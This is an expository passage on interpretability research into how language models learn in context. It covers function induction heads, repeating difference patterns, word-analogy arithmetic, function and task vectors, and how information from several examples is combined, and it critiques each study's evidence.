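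Hu and colleagues call this self-correction, meaning that later examples cancel errors from earlier ones. Information only flows forward through the prompt, so the later positions must be responding to the earlier ones, but they could simply be adding less when the signal is already strong. Correlations can't distinguish these explanations, so a better test would be to patch an error into an early example and measure the response at the later ones.

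*Learning to grok* (2024) found a simpler version of this division of labour in small transformers trained from scratch on modular arithmetic. In a two-layer model, a head in layer 1 attended only to the current token and the two before it, so it could collect the numbers of one example. A head in layer 2 then compared examples. Models trained on too few different tasks lacked this structure and failed on new tasks.

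### When 1 + 1 = 3

In the addition experiments, the examples supply the whole rule, whereas *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses examples that change a rule the model already has. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model can follow ordinary arithmetic and answer "6", or follow the examples and answer "7".

All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra 1, and more examples always helped. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, were almost perfect with eight examples. In this test the right answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models couldn't have copied it.

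To find the mechanism in Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues ran it on the off-by-one prompt and on a matching prompt with correct sums. Using path patching, they measured how far states from the ordinary run moved the logit difference between "6" and "7" back towards ordinary addition. Ten heads had a direct effect on the output of more than 2%. The strongest, 39.7, accounted for 27%. They then worked backwards from these heads and proposed the following account:

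1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model is already set to produce "2".
2. The next token is "3". At that position, previous-token heads attend to the "=" and record the mismatch.
3. At the last "=", six function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and bring over the extra +1.
4. Four heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to settle the output.

The arrangement resembles ordinary induction, except that the later heads carry over a change to the answer instead of a token. Step 2 is the least certain. Path patching shows that the previous-token heads affect the function induction heads, and attention patterns show where the previous-token heads get their information, but neither directly shows that these heads record a mismatch.

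The evidence for step 3 is much stronger. With 16 examples and numbers from 0 to 9, the model got 86% of off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from the ordinary run, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the outputs to zero or to their average had the same effect, while replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little. The model could still add, so general damage can't explain the loss, though it might explain the errors Lan and colleagues found when they removed the sequence heads from Llama-2-7B.

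Each head contributes a different part of the extra +1. Ye and colleagues added the output of one head at a time while the model processed prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where it would normally repeat the number. Head 39.7 raised the logit of the next number, head 32.1 raised the logits of all larger digits, and head 28.6 lowered the logit of the number below. Adding the outputs of nine heads together produced the full shift. Head 25.13 mattered most when the examples were off by two in either direction.

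Most of the function induction heads are late in the network, whereas Hu and colleagues found theirs near the middle. Ye and colleagues suggest that late layers do the late steps of a task, since the model must have the ordinary sum before it can add 1. Logit lens readings are consistent with this, because the runs on the two prompts diverged clearly only after layer 25 of 42.

The same six heads matter for other tasks that shift an answer, such as multiple-choice questions where every answer moves by one letter and a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later. Removing the heads greatly reduced accuracy on both tasks, but not to zero, so other heads must help.

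Gemma-2 9B learned something from examples about how base-8 sums differ from base-10 sums, but not when they differ. In base 8 the digits stop at 7, so 25 + 16 is 43, not 41. The answer differs from the base-10 one only when a column carries. Given 32 examples, the model changed 7% of the answers that should have stayed the same and failed to correct over 80% of those that should have changed.

Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though the last group was less distinct in Mistral. They did not test small models. Their circuit is also incomplete. They searched for it using only four examples, with which Gemma-2 9B was right 33% of the time. They also left out the MLPs, which may be what adds the 1.

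### Sequences whose differences repeat

A sequence can also hide its rule in the steps between numbers. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could find a repeating pattern of differences. Part of one sequence looks like this:

> 403, 405, 400, …, 411, 417, 409, …, 436, 438, 433, …, 444, 450,

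The last difference, from 444 to 450, is 6. The earlier difference from 411 to 417 was also 6, and the one after it was −8, so the answer is 450 − 8 = 442. An ordinary induction head can't copy 442, because it appears nowhere in the prompt. A head that matched and copied differences could supply the −8, but another component would then have to add it to 450.

Chowdhury and colleagues report strong performance on 10,000 such sequences, with a mean absolute error of 4.27 and an $R^2$ of 0.9958, meaning that the predictions account for 99.58% of the variance in the right answers. Neither figure shows that the model found the pattern. The steps are whole numbers from −9 to 9, excluding zero, and their average size is about 5. A model that just repeated the last number would therefore have a mean error of about 5, not much worse than 4.27.

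The $R^2$ is even less informative. The average squared step is about 31.7. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, their variance is about 83,000, and repeating the last number would give

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{31.7}{83{,}000} \approx 0.9996$$

This is higher than the model's score. Repetition would do better than the model unless the answers had a standard deviation below about 87. The model may still have solved many sequences exactly, since a few very large errors could account for both figures. The share of exact answers would be a much better measure.

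Chowdhury and colleagues trained linear probes to read the −8 from the model's state at "409". From about layer 8, the probes reached an $R^2$ above 0.8 on new sequences. A control probe for the same difference at the end of the prompt failed. Since "409" comes before the repetition begins, the model must compute the difference before there is any repeated pattern to use it for.

Next they tested whether the model uses the stored difference. They made a sequence in which every number was 100, and patched in the state from one position of the original sequence at a time. They also patched the query vector at the final comma, so that the heads there would attend to the same positions as in the original run. If the model reads −8 from the position of "409" and adds it to the last number, patching that position should make 92 more likely. Patching it did raise the probability of the last number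 plus the stored difference, mainly from layer 14 onwards.

This also helps to rule out another way of solving the task. The second half of the sequence is the first half plus 33, so a model could find "409" and add 33 to get 442 without using the differences between neighbours. But in the patched run the other numbers were all 100, so the model could get the −8 only from the position of "409".

Because the patched query vector determines where the final position attends, the experiment shows that the model can add a stored difference, but not how it finds the right one. Chowdhury and colleagues also used only 100 sequences that the model had solved exactly, so the results describe what happens when it succeeds, which may be a minority of cases.

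Chowdhury and colleagues studied the search step by swapping the key vectors of "417" and "409". If attention heads choose a difference by its key vector alone, the model should now add 6 instead of −8. The swap made the answer with 6 more likely and the right answer less likely, but the right answer was still the more likely of the two. They conclude that the model prioritizes the difference itself over its position. The result could also mean that the swap only partly redirected attention.

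### Examples that show only the format

A worked example can improve a model's accuracy at arithmetic even when the prompt already states the rule. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "1+3+4=8. 6+6+3=", where the plus signs specify the operation. Including the single example raised the accuracy of Pythia-12B from 28.3% to 52.1%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, on larger numbers, from 30.0% to 76.7%.

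To find out why, they changed parts of the example and tested Pythia-12B again. They used only problems that the model got right with the example and wrong without it, so its accuracy with the unchanged example was 100%.

| Change to "1+3+4=8" | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Non-numerical words or symbols in place of 1, 3 and 4 | 69.4 |
| Wrong result ("15") | 37.4 |
| Right result as a word ("eight") | 30.6 |
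| Wrong result as a word ("fifteen") | 29.2 |
| A non-numerical word or symbol as the result | 0 |

Polyakov and colleagues conclude that a consistent format matters more than a correct example. The table supports this only weakly. Scores differ by about 7 percentage points between examples with a wrong result and examples with the right result written in words. Part of that gap may be due to marking, since the model often answered in the wrong format after an example that ended in a word. The selection also exaggerates every drop. If a model only just solves a problem with one particular example, almost any change may make it fail, and even a different correct example would probably score below 100%.

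Their experiment with function vectors is better evidence. They averaged the outputs of selected heads over examples with various operations, so the vector is unlikely to specify addition or multiplication. Adding it to prompts without examples raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on numerals from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. On problems written in words, it provided about three quarters of the gain from a real example. In Llama-3.1-8B it raised accuracy from 30% to 55%, a little over half the gain, so for that model the examples probably supply something besides the format.

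## Completing word analogies

The capitals prompt is a word analogy: Warsaw is to Poland as some other city is to China. Its examples give the model a relation between words instead of a number to add, as in the addition prompts. The model also has to know China's capital, which the prompt doesn't contain. Before transformers existed, researchers could solve some analogies like this by adding and subtracting vectors that stand for words. Language models seem to do something similar in their late layers, though only for some relations.

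### Arithmetic on word vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors of a neural network that had learned to predict the next word in broadcast news. They found that pairs of words with the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. The step from "apple" to "apples", for example, is close to the step from "car" to "cars". To complete an analogy, they take the step from the solved pair and add it to the third word:

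$$y = x_{\text{Warsaw}} - x_{\text{Poland}} + x_{\text{China}}$$

No word is likely to lie exactly at $y$, so the answer is the word whose vector has the most similar direction:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \frac{x_w \cdot y}{\lVert x_w \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Mikolov and colleagues tested their vectors on 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" They got 39.6% right with their largest vectors, while guessing would get well under 1%.

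In practice, the method needs a rule that excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested the method without this rule on 14 kinds of analogy, including capitals. The closest word was the third word in the question in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%. Without the rule, the method would usually answer "China" in the example above.

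According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), this happens because the steps for different pairs aren't similar enough. A short calculation shows how similar they would have to be. Let all word vectors have length 1, let $p$ be the step from Poland to Warsaw, and let $q$ be the step from China to Beijing. "Beijing" then beats "China" only if

$$p \cdot q > 1 - x_{\text{China}} \cdot x_{\text{Beijing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q \rVert^2$$

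The borrowed step has to go more than halfway towards Beijing. If the two steps have the same length, the angle between them must therefore be less than 60 degrees. Linzen's 93% means that the borrowed step usually doesn't get more than halfway.

Excluding the input words can also make the arithmetic look more useful than it is. Linzen tried ignoring the solved pair and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word. This got 70% of plurals right, because a plural tends to be close to its singular. Even subtracting the step between the solved pair, instead of adding it, got 45% of plurals right. But averaged over all 14 kinds of analogy, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour only 24%, so adding the step does help.

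Accuracy also depends on the direction of the analogy. For well-known capitals, it was 90% from capital to country but 53% from country to capital, the direction of the capitals prompt. Both directions use the same step with opposite signs, so a test of the step alone should have given equal scores. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, also lists lower accuracy for less similar words as one of the method's known problems.

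### From "Poland" to "Warsaw", layer by layer

Merullo and colleagues looked for similar arithmetic in six models, from GPT-2 Small to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens at the last position of capitals prompts with one solved question. For Poland, Merullo and colleagues report this progression through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium:

| Layers | Top token |
|---|---|
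| 0–14 | unrelated tokens, such as "A" and "St" |
| 15–18 | "Poland" |
| 19–23 | "Warsaw" |

They call the appearance of "Poland" argument formation, the switch to "Warsaw" function application, and the last stretch, where the word stays the same, saturation. On average, these stages came in the same order in most of the models, and also when the task was to capitalise a word or put a verb into the past tense. The switch usually came about two thirds of the way through the network.

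The pattern looked clearer in larger models, but this may be partly because of how it was measured. Merullo and colleagues took readings only after each layer's MLP. In a model with few layers, the input word could become the top-ranked word and then be replaced by the answer between two readings. Their curves also average only the prompts that the model got right.

### Moving the update to another prompt

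In the Poland example, the residual stream still decodes as "Poland" after the attention heads of layer 19 and as "Warsaw" after the MLP, so the vector that this MLP adds must be enough to change one into the other. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector and tested it on prompts with no mention of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". GPT-2 Medium would normally continue this pattern with "China". They replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector and checked whether the model predicted "Beijing".

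They did the same for the other two tasks, again taking each vector from a single example:

| Task | Source of the vector | Right answer on top (%) | No real effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Poland, Warsaw | 21.3 | 37 |
| Capitalise a word | brown, Brown | 53.5 | 4 |
| Verb to past tense | abolish, abolished | 7.8 | 19 |

The vector often raised the correct answer's rank without bringing it to first place. For capitals, the mean reciprocal rank (which counts first place as 1, second as 1/2 and so on) rose from about 1/10 to about 1/3. The 21.3% of capitals in first place contribute 0.21 of that, so the rest average about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place. The Poland vector also raised the mean reciprocal rank for capitals of US states, from about 1/17 to 1/4.

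Merullo and colleagues describe the vector as applying a function that gets the capital. It's worth working out how much of that job a fixed vector can do. Let $x$ be the state that represents the country, $v$ the saved vector, and $u_t$ the direction that the final matrix uses for token $t$. Leaving aside rescaling and the attention heads that still operate in the last layers,

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot (x + v) = u_t \cdot x + u_t \cdot v$$

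The second term is the same for every country. The vector can raise the scores of capitals above those of countries, but it changes the gap between "Beijing" and "Tokyo" by the same amount whether the country is China or Japan. The state for "China" must therefore already give "Beijing" a higher score than "Tokyo", and adding the vector lets that difference determine the answer. Word vectors work the same way, since the step from Poland to Warsaw contains no information about China.

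The failures are also similar. When the saved vector had no effect, the top token was usually still the country, just as the closest word to $y$ is usually "China". Sometimes it was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium had only a weak association between some countries and their capitals, especially those that people write about less.

Replacing the output of a single MLP at any layer from 18 onwards raised the answer by about the same amount, but not to first place. This suggests that several consecutive layers make similar small updates.

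The vector also raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0% on questions that had no solved example. Some of that gain must come from getting GPT-2 Medium to start its answer with the capital instead of writing a full sentence.

### Which relations work this way

The three main tasks are roughly one-to-one, meaning that each input has its own answer. Merullo and colleagues tested six more relations on GPT-2 Medium, again with one solved example. The last column of the table shows whether they judged that the input word became the model's top prediction before the answer did.

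| Relation | Type | Accuracy (%) | Input word first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| able, unable | one-to-one | 12.0 | yes |
| become, becomes | one-to-one | 22.4 | yes |
| album, albums | one-to-one | 51.6 | only sometimes |
| anaconda, snake | many-to-many | 30.4 | no |
| Balzac, French | many-to-one | 73.2 | no |
| Argentina, Spanish | many-to-many | 71.2 | no |

GPT-2 Medium did best on nationalities and languages, where the pattern was absent, so it must have another way of recalling facts, one that can work better.

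Addition would suit one-to-one relations because adding the same vector to two different vectors can't give the same result. "Balzac" and "Hugo" would need identical vectors for both sums to equal "French" exactly. The sum only has to be closer to "French" than to any other word, so the writers' vectors can differ somewhat, but this condition is harder to meet when more people share a nationality. Word vectors have trouble with the same kinds of relation. However, Merullo and colleagues tested these six relations only with the logit lens, which can miss information, and didn't move any vectors between prompts.

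Addition also seems to be an incomplete account of grammatical relations. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tried to predict a model's final state $o$ from the middle-layer state $s$ of the input word. They compared three formulas:

$$o \approx s + b, \qquad o \approx W s, \qquad o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The formula $s + b$ is plain vector addition. The other two formulas include a matrix $W$, which can rotate and stretch the state. $W$ is a measure of how the final state changes with small changes to $s$, averaged over several word pairs. Each formula was scored by how often it led to the same top token as the full model.

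In GPT-J, the matrix alone matched the model in 90% of cases across 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural. Adding $b$ raised this to 95%. On factual and semantic relations, the matrix alone matched the model in 40% of cases, and the combination in 61%. Addition alone failed to reproduce the relations between word forms. It did better on the typical colours of things, which Xia and Kalita tested in several languages with Llama-7B, scoring 45%, compared with 19% for the matrix alone and 70% for the combination.

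These results fit the low past-tense score Merullo and colleagues got when they moved a fixed vector. They are also compatible with a late additive update, because the two studies looked at different steps. Xia and Kalita used a matrix to summarise everything between the input word's middle-layer state and the final output, whereas the fixed vector acts only after information about the word has reached the last position. Xia and Kalita measured agreement with the model's output but did not test whether the model uses such a matrix.

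### Recall and retrieval

The late MLPs seem to matter mainly when the answer has to come from training. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a version of the capitals prompt that began by stating the capitals of Somalia and Poland. "Warsaw" became the top token at layer 16, three layers earlier than with the original prompt, and "Poland" was never the top token.

For a more closely matched comparison, Merullo and colleagues asked about the colours of objects listed in the prompt, using two versions of the prompt that differ by a single letter. When the answer in the solved example is "silver", the model only has to copy the next colour from the text, but when it is "Silver", the model also has to capitalise the colour. They then removed MLPs from BLOOM, starting at the last layer and working down. Removing 24 MLPs, which together hold 39 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17% on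 the copying version and by 73%, to almost nothing, on the capitalising version.

The colour result is better evidence than a similar result for capitals, because stating the capital in the prompt makes that task much easier from the start. But the colour result concerns a change of spelling, which is a very modest kind of recall.

Another test supports the idea that the late MLPs contribute one simple shift here. GPT-2 Medium got 4.5% of the capitalising questions right with the top third of its MLPs removed. Adding the saved capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, compared with 41% for the intact model. Subtracting the vector instead reduced accuracy to zero.

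Attention heads can do the remaining copying. Merullo and colleagues speculate that heads also bring "Poland" to the last position, where the MLPs change it into "Warsaw". In another account of factual recall, the model gathers facts about Poland at the position of "Poland", and heads carry the relevant fact to the last position. How the two mechanisms interact is unclear.

### Finding a relation and applying it

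Merullo and colleagues' prompts state the relation, as in "the capital of Poland", so the model doesn't have to work it out from the example. To complete "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", the model has to find the relation between a novel and its author, then apply it to *1984* to get George Orwell. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied such prompts in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The main works on this question include no comparable study of small models, so these findings may not apply to them.

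Before looking inside the models, they filtered the analogies in two ways:

- The model had to know both facts. It had to complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is" correctly.
- The model had to need the first pair. If it could already answer "George Orwell" after "1984 is to", or with Jane Austen missing from the prompt, they dropped the analogy.

Of the analogies that remained, Qwen2.5-14B got 57% right, Llama-2-13B 47% and Gemma-7B 43%. The models had learned the facts in every case, so a large share of the failures must come from the analogy itself. The second filter tends to remove easy analogies, so these scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample.

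Lee and colleagues then used attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to one earlier part of the prompt, across a fifth of the layers at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers clearly hurt performance, and the effect appeared slightly earlier for "Jane Austen". By those layers, the second name in the first pair evidently contains whatever information the model needs from that pair. In analogies that the model got wrong, blocking the word "as" in early and middle layers often changed the answer. This shows that the word influenced the answer, but not that it caused the error.

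The study used Patchscopes to move the vectors into other prompts and find out what they contained. Some prompts asked for a description of the entity, while others gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and then had the model name the relation for a new pair. Information about the entities was equally present whether the model had completed the analogy correctly or not, but the relation was much harder to recover when it had answered wrongly.

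The relation test has a weakness, because the second prompt supplies the other member of the pair in words. Given "Persuasion" in the text and a vector that only identifies Jane Austen, a model could infer "author of" from the two together. Some relations may also be harder both to name and to use, and those would appear more often among the wrong cases.

Two further experiments give better evidence. Lee and colleagues took analogies that the model had got wrong for three relations (author, composer and official language) and replaced the first pair in each with a pair from an analogy it had got right. If the model still failed, they patched states from the second name, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of "as".

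| Model | Corrected by a new first pair (%) | Remaining errors corrected by patching "as" (%) | Corrected in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38.4 | 38.1 | 61.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 25.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6 | 30.5 | 55.3 |

The model may have made the errors that a new first pair corrected because it had failed to find the relation, although any new pair might have changed some borderline answers. But the model still failed in 62% to 68% of cases, even though the new pair came from an analogy it had solved. The states at the new first pair and at "as" don't depend on what comes later, so they were exactly the same as in the solved analogy, and whatever the model had found in that pair was available again. These remaining errors must therefore have arisen from the third entity onwards, when the model had to apply the relation.

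Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually find it hard to discover a relation but fairly easy to apply one. They base the comparison on earlier psychology research and didn't test people on the same analogies.

The figures for patching "as" are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layer and reported the best one. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 combinations, and the best of so many will look good partly by chance. They could have avoided this by choosing the layers on half the cases and measuring the effect on the other half. The pattern across layers is still informative. Patching worked best when it took states from the first half of the network and inserted them into early layers at "as", leaving many layers to process them.

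### Learning analogies from ordinary text

Ordinary text rarely contains lists like "Poland : Warsaw, Japan : Tokyo", so it isn't obvious how a language model learns to complete them. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) shows that a much simpler kind of model can complete them just by learning which words occur together.

They used a variant of the continuous bag of words, an older type of language model that predicts a missing word from all the other words in its sentence. It has no attention heads and ignores word order. Each word $k$ has two vectors, $u_k$ for when it is the missing word and $v_k$ for when it is part of the context. For a sentence of $I$ words, the model uses

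$$P(x_i = k) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u_k \cdot \sum_{j \neq i} v_{x_j}}{I-1}\right)$$

If "China" and "Beijing" often appear in the same sentence, training gives them vectors that raise each other's probability, so "China" in the prompt makes "Beijing" more likely. "Poland" makes "Warsaw" more likely in the same way, but "Warsaw" is already in the prompt. The training sentences in this set-up never repeat a word, so the model is presumably unlikely to produce "Warsaw" again.

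Wibisono and Wang prove when this works. Suppose there are $K$ countries, and each training sentence has $S$ words, including exactly one country and its capital. With a very large number of other words and a squared-error loss, the model completes a prompt with $\ell$ solved examples correctly if and only if

$$2\ell + 1 < K\,\frac{(S-1)^2}{(S-2)^2}$$

With 10 countries and sentences of 8 words, the right-hand side is about 13.6, so the model can complete the analogy with up to six examples. With more, it predicts one of the other words. The examples don't help here, because the query country is enough to identify the capital and every extra example weakens its effect.

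Examples become useful when a country has two possible partners, such as its capital and its currency. If each training sentence contains two pairs of the same kind, capitals appear alongside other capitals. "Warsaw" and "Tokyo" in the prompt then make "Beijing" more likely than "yuan". In simulations where no sentence had more than one pair and the surrounding words gave no clue, the model chose between the two partners roughly at random.

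Wibisono and Wang say that transformers may not learn analogies this way. They generated text in which a capital could appear anywhere in the same sentence as its country, while a country's Olympic code always came directly after the country. They trained both kinds of model on this text and found a large difference between them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | 1 example | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
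|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, capitals | 81 | 82 | 78 | 73 | 65 |
| Bag of words, Olympic codes | 15 | 38 | 59 | 71 | 79 |
| Five-layer transformer, capitals | 0 | 15 | 34 | 22 | 7 |
| Five-layer transformer, Olympic codes | 100 | 77 | 78 | 97 | 99 |

The transformer got 77% to 100% right when the training text had the same word order as the prompt, but at most 34% when the words only occurred together. In another experiment, most of the pairs appeared in six-word sentences that began with the capital and ended with the country. The transformer never gave the right capital, regardless of the number of examples. In real text, capitals appear in many arrangements, some close to the prompt's, which may be why real models can do the task.

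Wibisono and Wang also tested Llama 2 on prompts with six solved examples. It gave the correct capital for 96% of countries whose capital is also the largest city and for 58% of the rest. They point out that larger cities appear more often in training text, which fits an explanation based on co-occurrence. But the model could also be confusing the capital with the largest city, which produces an error only when they are different cities. They tried to prevent this by including three countries whose capital isn't the largest city among the six examples in each prompt.

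### Reading relations from hidden states

Another approach is to test whether a model's states contain the relation between two words. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes on three models, using sentences such as "Consider A and B together" with different word pairs in place of A and B. Each probe classified B as a synonym, antonym, hypernym (more general term) or hyponym (more specific term) of A, or as unrelated to it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer.

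| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 49 | 54 | 74 |
| Antonym | 68 | 73 | 98 |
| More general term | 54 | 56 | 75 |
| More specific term | 58 | 64 | 84 |
| Unrelated | 55 | 68 | 93 |

Even the 70-million-parameter model contains some information about all these relations, mostly spread across its middle layers. The probes were less reliable at identifying a relation's direction. When Diera and Scherp reversed the two words, so that "more general" became "more specific" and vice versa, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for hypernyms and by 24 to 29 points for hyponyms.

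Diera and Scherp then looked for a small set of features that carried each relation, using sparse autoencoders like the one that revealed the mod-10 features. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a relation's features to the state for an unrelated pair made the probe 66 to 79 percentage points more likely to predict that relation. In GPT-2 Small, the increase was at most 9 points. These results are weak evidence about how a model completes analogies. The features were chosen because they had the most weight in a probe, so a large effect on the probe's output is to be expected. Diera and Scherp didn't measure the effect on the model's next token, and they limit their claims accordingly.

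### Letter strings and altered alphabets

Letter-string analogies, such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?", don't require facts about the world. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, matched or beat university students on such problems. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and several GPT models the same kinds of problems with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the models' accuracy dropped. A component that learned the usual alphabet in training, as a successor head does, would promote the wrong letter in these problems. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language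 models were known to do badly. They reported that GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting. This makes counting a plausible cause of the errors, although the code also does part of the task. All of these models are much larger than the ones in which researchers have traced circuits, and GPT-2 Small had trouble even with letter sequences in the normal order.

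## How information from several examples is combined

At the final colon of "Poland : Warsaw, Japan : Tokyo, China :", the model has to combine the solved pairs into one signal for what to do with "China". Hu and colleagues found that, for addition, a few attention heads sum what each example contributes. Other researchers looked for a similar signal across many tasks, including naming capitals, and found that one vector can often replace the examples, though less reliably in some models than in others.

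### Building a function vector

The standard method comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. It uses activation patching to find the heads that carry the task. For capitals, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on many intact prompts, keeping only those it answers correctly. For each head $h$, average its output $a_h$ at the last position over this set of prompts $P_t$:

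$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

2. Shuffle the answers, as in "Poland : Tokyo, Japan : Warsaw, China :". The examples no longer show the relation, so "Beijing" becomes less likely.
3. Run the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ again with one head's output replaced by its average, and record the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{gain}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

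4. Average each head's gain over all prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the average outputs of the top heads $\mathcal{A}$ to get the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of the 448 heads. These ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

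To test the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, including capitals, for only the queries the model got right with ten intact examples.

| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J | average of the whole residual stream at one layer | 79.5 | 9.5 |
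| GPT-J | function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The test without examples is stricter, because shuffled examples still show what kind of answer the prompt calls for. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

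Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers after it. They found that the vectors have much less effect in late layers. A function vector also can't work simply by shifting each word to its answer, because if adding $v$ to "hot" gave "cold" and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then $2v$ would be zero. The vector that Merullo and colleagues moved between prompts acted much later in the model, where it replaced the outputs of the last MLPs.

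### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler procedure. They gave the model a prompt with examples and a dummy query, and stored the whole residual stream at the last position after one middle layer. Then they ran the model on the real query without examples, replacing the state at the last position after the same layer with the stored one. Because the stored state came from a prompt with a dummy query, it can't contain the answer to the real one.

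"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" reports tests of 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Using the best layer for each model, the task vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, the models reached 10% to 20% of that accuracy.

In a second test, the examples stayed in the prompt, but the vector came from prompts for a different task. In one case, the examples showed the task of giving the next letter, while the vector came from prompts that capitalise a letter. Accuracy on the vector's task was 77% in this case, and 78% and 95% for two other pairs of tasks. The model evidently takes little more information from the examples after the layer where the vector is inserted.

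A task vector comes from a single prompt and replaces the whole state at its position, so it may carry more than the task. A function vector contains only the average outputs of selected heads and leaves the rest of the state in place. Unlike a task vector, it also shows which heads matter.

### From separate examples to a shared signal

Neither method shows how the model combines several pairs into one state. Bakalova and colleagues traced this in Gemma-2 2B by cutting links between positions in the prompt. To cut the link from one position to a later one, they replaced the key and value vectors that the later position received from the earlier one with vectors from a prompt of random words. They did this in every layer and head, while all other positions still received the original vectors.

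The researchers began with a version of the model that kept the examples separate. Information could flow from each input to its own answer, and from the answers and the query to the last position. They then restored some links between examples, choosing the simplest set that worked well for each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten examples.

| Task | Full model | Examples kept separate | Chosen links restored |
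|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100 | 96 | none needed |
| Verb to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Person to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Capitalise a word | 99 | 55 | 97 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |

Each figure comes from 100 test queries, so gaps of a few points could be noise, but the gaps for capitals and capitalising are far too large for that. When the examples couldn't interact, accuracy on capitals stayed between 33% and 41% with three to ten examples, so adding more examples didn't make up for the lack of interaction.

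For capitals, the restored links ran from each country to the next country and from each capital to the next capital. Bakalova and colleagues tested what these links carry by feeding them states from altered prompts. Accuracy held up when the earlier countries were replaced with other countries, but fell when they were replaced with words that weren't countries. The same was true of the capitals. The links therefore seem to carry the category of the words, which might help with an ambiguous name like Georgia.

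The links from the answers to the last position carry information about which task to do. The model did just as well when these links used states from other valid examples, but mismatched pairs such as France with London made it fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming a person's sport, any combination of people and sports was enough.

Links between examples operate mostly in the lower half of the network, while the links that gather information at the last position operate mostly in the middle and upper layers. Bakalova and colleagues call this strategy contextualise-then-aggregate. They also ran Todd and colleagues' procedure for identifying function-vector heads on each task, and the ten highest-ranking heads worked mainly on the links from the answers to the last position. Function-vector heads therefore seem to gather the information after earlier heads have prepared the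 examples.

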